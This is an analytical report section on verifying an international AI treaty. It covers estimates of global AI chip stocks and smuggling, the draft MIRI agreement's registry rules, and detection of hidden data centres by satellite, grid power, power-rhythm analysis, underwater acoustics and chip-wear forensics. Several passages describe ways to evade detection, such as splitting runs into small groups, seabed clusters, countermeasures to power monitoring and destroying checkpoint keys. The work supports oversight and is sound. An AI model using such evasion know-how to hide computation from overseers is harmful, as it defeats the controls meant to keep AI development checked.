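Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as "chips", but *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, gives the figure in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 processors counts as about 2.3. A hundred thousand missing H100-equivalents could therefore be only about 43,000 TPUv7s. Inspectors count physical chips, so they would need a separate tally for each chip model.

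The table breaks the total down further. The first figure is 71% of 20.2 million, because Epoch AI puts the share held by the five largest American owners at 71%. The table also draws on Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---:|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | Shares of Nvidia's revenue; estimated output of Google's and Amazon's own chips |
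| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 | Its reported chip numbers and power capacity |
| xAI, an AI developer | 0.55 | Capacity of its two main data centres |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | Sales of chips made for China, and Huawei's output |
| Everybody else | 3.36 | What remains |

The columns add up only because the last line is a remainder. Epoch AI estimates total sales, subtracts what the large buyers probably bought and assigns the rest to other owners. Unlike nuclear inspectors, it has no closing stock to measure. If Microsoft had half a million fewer H100-equivalents than Epoch AI estimates, the last line would grow by half a million and the total would still be 20.2 million.

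Even when the owners are known, the number of chips they hold is mostly inferred from financial data. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. By its figures, xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents are around 3% of all Nvidia's AI chip sales since 2022, so an error of one percentage point in a buyer's share would change that buyer's total by more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own processors at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, but with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

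The estimate for CoreWeave is closer to a physical inventory. The company disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculated from the year's additions that each new GPU used 1,472 watts, including its share of other equipment. This was close to the 1,454 watts suggested by server specifications, so the two disclosures were consistent. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, so Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips.

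Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that time, because servers take time to assemble and install. Even if nobody had hidden any chips, an inspector who visited every working data centre then would have found several million fewer H100-equivalents than had been sold.

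### The million that may have no known owner

Investigators could probably identify most of the remaining owners. Smaller cloud companies may hold most of the remaining Nvidia chips, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high, since a million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days.

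The million is a judgement, not a calculated figure, and it limits only the number of chips with no known owner. A government could also build a secret data centre with chips that a company is known to own. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country a chip is in. A separate Epoch AI project maps individual sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the project covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. That is much more than the 15% Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but more than half of the world's AI compute remains unmapped. Most of the unmapped sites are probably ordinary data centres.

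### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Some of the chips in the last line of the balance are probably in China. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got chips mainly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, not through the largest buyers. In April 2026 it estimated the quantity of smuggled chips with two models. The diversion model counts chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the resale model counts chips on sale inside China. Since a smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, the two totals should roughly agree.

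The diversion model starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of that. Let *A* be the amount in these cases that plausibly reached China, *q* the accuracy of the reports, and *d* the fraction of all smuggling that somebody has detected. The total is then:

*S* = *A* × *q* / *d*

Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the Megaspeed gap and all the smaller cases gives a rough value for *A* of 190,000. With Epoch AI's middle values of 80% for *q* and 25% for *d*, *S* is about 610,000. If investigators had detected 80% of smuggling, *S* would be 190,000, and if they had detected 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI drew the uncertain values at random many times and got a median for *S* of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

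The result therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but investigators have known of large-scale chip smuggling for only a few years. Epoch AI's text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while one of its notes gives 10% to 60%.

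The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. A New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers during the period in 2025 when the United States was blocking H20 sales. It then scales up the total, assuming that these sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

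Epoch AI averaged the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, and arrived at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval as if the models were independent, but they share several cases and rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

Two earlier estimates gave similar results. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria made the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives the medians and 90% intervals as Epoch AI reports them.

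| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

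The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved a larger share of newer, faster models. The agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

### How precise the count would have to be

To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors need a count of the world's AI chips with an uncertainty smaller than the cluster. The table shows three cluster sizes as fractions of the world's stock. The last column assumes 60 million because Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled.

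| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million | Share of 60 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.017% |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 0.00003% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips may be unaccounted for, about 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. That is ten times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster, so the count can't rule one out. The interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide.

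This is comparable to detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, or 0.1% of the material that the reprocessing plant described earlier handles in a year. If errors in the chip count were normally distributed, inspectors would need a standard deviation of no more than about 30,000 chips, or 0.15% of the stock, to have a 95% chance of detecting 100,000 missing chips with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

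The ledger would also have to be up to date. The stock grew by an average of about 37,000 H100-equivalents a day in 2025, so a ledger three days out of date could be wrong by more than 100,000.

Inspectors could make the task easier by balancing each country separately. 100,000 hidden chips would be about 9% of what Chinese customers had acquired legally by the end of 2025, compared with 0.5% of the world total. But inspectors would then have to match every export with an import, and those records omit smuggled chips.

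### Why a real count could do better

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has to estimate sales from outside because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact figures, and most of its uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two. An inspectorate could demand the exact figures. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, so most of the production records would come from a few companies and their factories, including those in China.

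Inspectors can also count chips without the measurement error that affects uranium, although the records will still contain mistakes. If one serial number in a thousand were wrong, a list of 20 million chips would have 20,000 discrepancies, twice the number of chips in a hidden cluster of 10,000. But inspectors could investigate and correct each discrepancy, which they cannot do with the error in weighing uranium.

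Inspectors also wouldn't have to test every chip on the list. Suppose a country declares a million chips and 1% of them are missing or fake. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If only 16 were missing or fake, inspectors would need to test about 171,000 chips to have the same chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a large fraud at declared sites, though it can't reveal chips that were never on the list.

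### Why the opening balance would remain uncertain

Nobody tracked the chips that factories have already made, so inspectors would have to reconstruct several years of sales, including resales by brokers who may have kept no records or false ones. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa managed to reconstruct 15 years of operations, but only at two plants whose single owner wanted to cooperate. AI chips have passed through many distributors, server makers and cloud companies in dozens of countries.

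Owners also replace and scrap their chips. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips, which it thinks have only a small effect on the total. Even a small effect would matter to an inspector. If owners claimed to have scrapped 1% of the stock, that would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two hidden clusters of 100,000 each. Inspectors would struggle to check the claim, because chips sent to a recycler in 2024 are probably gone.

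A shortfall would not help inspectors decide where to search, because the missing chips would leave no trail of dust and would give off no heat if they were in crates.

### A draft agreement for keeping the books

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains draft rules that address several of these problems. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce this, the coalition would require every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Chips in different buildings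 would count as one group if fast connections linked them.

The draft's main provisions on stock correspond closely to the terms of a material balance:

| Term | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | Within 120 days, each country finds its clusters, brings them into declared sites and submits a register giving the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available |
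| Additions | Monitors follow new chips from the factory until installation, and plants that nobody can monitor stop making them |
| Removals | A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction |
| Closing stock | Countries update the register at least every 90 days, and inspectors check it |

Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. They would still own the chips and could keep using them remotely for permitted work, even if the chips had to move to another building. Governments could also buy broken chips to prevent anyone from repairing them for use at an undeclared site.

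The threshold of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The earlier estimate for the longer run was five years, but Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and higher utilisation.

They expect that authorities could find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything. Most chips are in large clusters, so the register would quickly cover most of the stock. The last few per cent would take longest, and anyone cheating would want to hide chips there.

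The exemption for small groups also limits how fully a register could account for the world's chips. If 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 had been in groups of 16 or fewer, about 200,000 H100-equivalents would lawfully have been missing from the register. Inspectors could not treat that gap as evidence of a violation, yet it would be large enough to conceal two clusters of 100,000. The draft forbids owners to combine exempt chips into larger clusters and asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain, but inspectors would have to register the exempt chips to detect one illegal group of 17 by accounting alone.

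Governments would do much of the searching in their own countries, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation may not give enough assurance if the government itself is hiding chips. They add foreign intelligence, interviews, whistleblower protection and challenge inspections, which one country can request at a suspected site in another.

Unlike a hidden stock of plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, so mistakes in the opening balance would gradually matter less if inspectors tracked all new production. Better algorithms could cancel out this effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. This is one reason their draft also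 restricts research into better algorithms.

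## Data centres on land and under water: heat and power as signals that stop when the machines do

Chips missing from global counts would be hard to find in crates. But training a model means running them, and thousands of running chips produce heat and noise and draw a lot of electricity. These signals can lead inspectors to a building only if someone measures them while the chips are running.

### What satellites can see

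A chip turns almost all its electricity into heat, so a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of about as much heat. Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what analysts look for in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. Cooling towers have large round fans on top, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Backup generators look like narrow boxes in neat rows, and a substation is typically a grey lot full of steel frames and transformers.

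Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units. FAS reports that Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

Unannounced data centres are harder to find. FAS warns that analysts may be unable to identify even a very large one without already knowing its location, because the buildings can be too generic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that visual images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Inspectors might therefore depend on tips, as they did in Iran and Syria.

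### The ten-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites, claiming that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW. They base this on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large facilities the test included, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten facilities, or about 94% if there were 50. The result for small sites is also uncertain, because a program that normally found half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

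They also give no rate of false alarms. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the number of commercial buildings in the United States at 5.9 million. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give inspectors 59,000 buildings to check. Measuring a detection rate also requires a sample of data centres whose locations are already known, so the rate may be lower for those that somebody has tried to hide.

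Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also argue that detection should become harder at about this size because smaller data centres use more ordinary cooling equipment. The last column of the table assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
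|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 290 days |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But most buildings are small, and 3% of 5.9 million is about 177,000, so analysts would have to look for an unusually large array rather than any tower. The smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external feature.

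All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide and call this part of their analysis very uncertain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images to be especially useful when inspectors can also visit suspect sites.

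Infrared cameras might help, because they measure heat directly. Wasil and colleagues (2024) called them "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run continuously. FAS leaves thermal images of data centres to future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them at 3.5-metre resolution.

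### Looking for chips in the electricity supply

Electricity data may reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can. Parshall examined groups of 16 H100s, the largest that an owner could leave unregistered under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The servers holding 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts (kW), including the chips themselves. Cooling brings the total to about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households use.

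Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site drawing 100 kW would go unnoticed among millions of ordinary customers, because many businesses use more than that. Parshall also considers how steady the demand is. A customer's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand. It is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night, and close to 1 for chips that run around the clock.

In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kW on average, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same proportion held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings that use that much power, about 3,700 would be this steady. A model designed to represent the whole country gives about eight such buildings, and inspectors could visit all of them in either case.

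Electricity companies already do similar work. Sacramento's utility identified customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average and passed their details to the police, who were looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, much as nuclear inspectors check that material is accounted for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, which implies an average of 24 kW each, about as much as 16 H100s use with their cooling.

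Power data would not single out chips that shared a meter with a much larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask a group of 16, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If the chips are at *k* of *M* possible sites and inspectors visit *n*, the chance that they miss every group is approximately:

(1 − *n*/*M*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Developers can split a training run between distant groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. Parshall calculates that finishing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within two years would take about 131 groups of 16 chips. For a 95% chance of finding at least one group, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits in that time, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, the American workplace-safety regulator makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

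A smaller run is harder to catch because there are fewer groups to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single group of 16 could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same two years. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of the 235,000 sites.

Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust grid and meter data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that has broken its rules, but much less so when the government itself is hiding the chips, because it may also control the electricity company. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid.

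With a faster meter, inspectors could learn something about what the chips were doing. During training, chips typically alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes more power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Chips answering users' requests have no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight countermeasures, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. That countermeasure raised the computation needed by 93% to 267% in small-scale training.

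These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. The method needs at least two readings a second. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, but they record only every 15 minutes or every hour. A 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles of calculation and exchange, so it doesn't show the rhythm.

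### Data centres on the seabed

A data centre's heat and noise are harder to detect under water. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could use an underwater data centre to evade an agreement. Small ones already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial units off Hainan. Teague and colleagues considered a much larger cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill about 75 to 100 capsules.

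The sea would carry the heat away. If *P* is the heat released each second, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth of water through which the heat mixes, the water warms by approximately:

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

Here *c* is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW into a current of 0.17 metres per second, and the heat mixes through 10 metres of water, the water warms by about 0.3°C. Sea temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. In almost still water the rise could exceed 2°C in summer, so Teague and colleagues think satellites might detect a cluster in a calm, shallow place.

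Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. An underwater microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 km away, although the estimate of the hum's loudness could be off by about 15 decibels in either direction. At that range, the microphone would generally have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so inspectors who heard it would still need a closer look, for example with sonar.

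An underwater cluster would be easier to detect during construction. The capsules need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build such submarines, and satellites can monitor their shipyards. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can help find any ship whose transponder is switched off. But this monitoring would not help inspectors if a country had laid the cable before the agreement took effect, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

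Repairs would provide further opportunities to detect an underwater data centre. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not every failure needs a technician, and Microsoft's sealed underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. But large training clusters depend on optical connections that people often have to unplug or clean by hand. An operator would have to install many spares or keep sending ships, which satellites could detect.

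Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could overcome these obstacles at great cost. But they consider underwater data centres a "comparatively unlikely" way to evade an agreement, since hiding a data centre on land would be easier. They still recommend that intelligence agencies monitor the technology.

### After the power goes off

When the machines stop, the heat and noise disappear quickly. In the example above, the current would replace the warm water over the cluster in about ten minutes, and the transformers would stop humming as soon as the power was cut. On land, the building and its cooling plant would remain, like the emptied calutron hall at Tarmiya, but Iraq's machines had also left uranium behind. Inspectors in an empty data hall could estimate how much power the equipment might have used, but they would find little to show whether it had trained a forbidden model or streamed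 films.

Inspectors who arrive late can still use measurements that others made at the time. Satellite companies keep old images, which are often easier to obtain than new ones. FAS used them to trace the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 showed two construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Images of an unfinished building can also show where the server racks will go, which later images of the roof would not.

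A picture can prove a violation if the rule concerns something visible. In Memphis, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. No photograph could show that xAI had exceeded a limit on training. Image coverage also has gaps, because clouds block the view and nobody photographs every place every day.

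Old electricity records can set an upper limit on how much computation a site did. At 1 kW per H100 and 40% of peak speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 70 GWh. If genuine records showed that a site had used only 7 GWh, inspectors could rule out a run of that size on H100s there. Inspectors in South Africa likewise used electricity records to check how much uranium a plant could have enriched. But the limit becomes less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after three years the same run might need only 17 GWh.

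Even combined, these records leave the use of a data centre uncertain. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, or how much. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and information about chips to estimate that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing. It names Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative".

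## DeepSeek's training run: what evidence remains once a model is finished

Inspectors who reach a data centre after a training run has ended might still find the chips, the disks and perhaps the finished model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described one such run in unusual detail in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company reported training its V3 language model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

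Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, so it exchanges data with other chips more slowly than an H100, though it calculates about as fast. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted the chip in October 2023. Training V3 required fewer than 2% of them.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have banned this run, which used about three times the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Suppose such a ban had been in force, DeepSeek had trained V3 in secret, and inspectors arrived a year later.

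### How use ages a chip

The chips would be slightly worn. Voltage on a transistor gradually traps electric charge in its insulating layer, which makes the transistor slower to switch. Engineers call this bias temperature instability because heat speeds it up. Current also pushes metal atoms along the wiring, thinning it in some places and piling up metal in others. This process, called electromigration, raises the wiring's resistance and can eventually break it.

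A ring oscillator can measure the slowing. It is a loop of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop has an odd number of them, so the signal comes back reversed each time and never settles. With *n* inverters that each take *τ* seconds to respond, the loop oscillates at a frequency of:

*f* = 1 / (2 × *n* × *τ*)

As the transistors age, *τ* rises and *f* falls. Engineers sometimes call a sensor of this kind a silicon odometer.

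Much of the research on these sensors is about fraud, because some dealers remove chips from discarded equipment and sell them as new. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that ring-oscillator sensors recognise used chips with more than 99% accuracy within a month of moderate use, and that purpose-built circuits can detect use after only a few days. But designers must build the sensor into the chip beforehand. Most of these sensors were for field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange, which makes a sensor cheap to add. In 2020 the researchers knew of no systems that included one. The 99% figure may therefore not apply to an H800.

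If a chip has no built-in sensor, analysts can compare its electrical behaviour with that of new chips. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes earlier work in which a machine-learning program used measurements from brand-new chips, such as their top speed and the lowest voltage at which they worked. To use this method, inspectors would need some unused H800s. Small manufacturing differences can cause errors even within one chip. One design compares an oscillator that is always on with another that rarely runs, but its accuracy is low because the two may have differed from the start. According to *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), temperature and supply voltage can also distort the readings.

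Even a good sensor would give only a rough estimate of how many hours a chip had been used. Engineers often model the slowing from bias temperature instability as proportional to a small power of the time in use, such as its sixth root. With a sixth root, half the slowing from a 57-day run would occur in the first 21 hours, which helps explain why sensors can recognise a used chip so soon. Later hours add very little, so if the H800s had worked constantly for a year, leaving out the 57 days spent on V3 would have reduced their slowing by only about 3%. Some of the wear also reverses when the voltage is off.

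Chip ageing would be most useful as evidence if an owner claimed that a batch of chips had never been unboxed, because clear signs of wear would contradict that. In a working data centre, inspectors would expect every chip to be worn, and they could not tell from the amount of wear whether the chips had trained V3, answered users' questions or forecast the weather.

Training is unlikely to leave a lasting record in a chip's memory cells. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) cites research that identifies recycled chips by the ageing of their memory cells. A cell that holds the same bit for weeks wears unevenly, which can change the value it tends to take at start-up, so unchanging data might leave a faint imprint. But training constantly rewrites the numbers in these cells, so the wear should largely even out. The cells on an H800 also hold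 only tens of megabytes, while V3's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. Most of the data in use sits in separate memory that loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

### What the machines record about themselves

Computers also record their own use. These records could reveal far more than wear, but the party being inspected controls nearly all of them.

| Record | Who controls it | How it could disappear | What it could show |
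|---|---|---|---|
| An AI chip's lifetime count of memory errors | The chip's owner | On many models, an administrator can reset it | That somebody has used the chip |
| A storage drive's count of hours powered and data written | The drive's owner | The owner replaces the drive or alters its firmware, the software built into it | How heavily somebody used the drive |
| Job logs | Whoever runs the cluster | An administrator deletes or edits them | Which programs ran, when and on which chips |
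| Checkpoints | The developer | The developer deletes them | The model at successive stages of training |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, which lets developers resume after a failure. Saving checkpoints wears storage drives only slightly. If DeepSeek had saved eight bytes for each of V3's 671 billion parameters, each checkpoint would have taken up about 5.4 terabytes. Saving one every hour for 57 days would have written about 7,300 terabytes, or 7.3 terabytes to each of 1,000 drives. That would use up about 0.05% of the life of an 8-terabyte drive that can be filled once a day for five years. The drive counts how much data is written to it, but 7.3 terabytes of films or scientific data would produce the same count.

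The checkpoints themselves would be much better evidence. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive for a while, so a forensic laboratory might recover some of them. But many drives encrypt everything they store, and an operator can make all of it unreadable within seconds by destroying the key. A year-old server with new drives would look suspicious, as Iran's renovated workshop did, though data centres also replace drives for ordinary reasons.

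If DeepSeek had rented the chips, the data centre's owner might have kept bills and logs. Inspectors could compare these with DeepSeek's own records, provided the owner was not helping to hide the run. Readings of the chips' activity could also help, but only if somebody had collected them during the run, since an inspector who arrives a year later cannot take them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including 867 training runs.

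### From the finished model back to the computation

DeepSeek published V3's weights, the numbers that training had adjusted, so outsiders can work backwards from the model. Training processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is therefore about:

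*C* = 6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

DeepSeek's other figures fit this total. It spent 2.664 million chip-hours on the main stage of training, which implies about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second per chip. That is roughly 35% of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a plausible rate for a large cluster.

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, also estimates the number of chips. Its estimate for V3 is 2,000 to 2,500, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the researchers had to assume how efficiently the chips worked and how long the run lasted. At 35% of peak speed, 500 H800s could have trained the same model in about 220 days. For V4-Pro, a newer DeepSeek model, the estimate ranges from 750 to 6,000 chips.

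The formula also needs the number of tokens, which can't be determined from the finished file. Outsiders can count V3's parameters, but training on twice as much text would have doubled the computation without making the file any larger. Outsiders therefore depend on what the developer discloses. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which scores developers on such disclosures, asks for the number of chips to one significant figure. By that standard, DeepSeek could have reported 2,000 chips, which might mean anything from 1,500 to 2,500.

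If the token count is right, the total sets a minimum number of chip-hours for the run. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and an H800 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at that precision. Even at that speed, without a pause, the run would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so 50 H800s could not have finished it in a year.

### Why skill is a poor guide to computation

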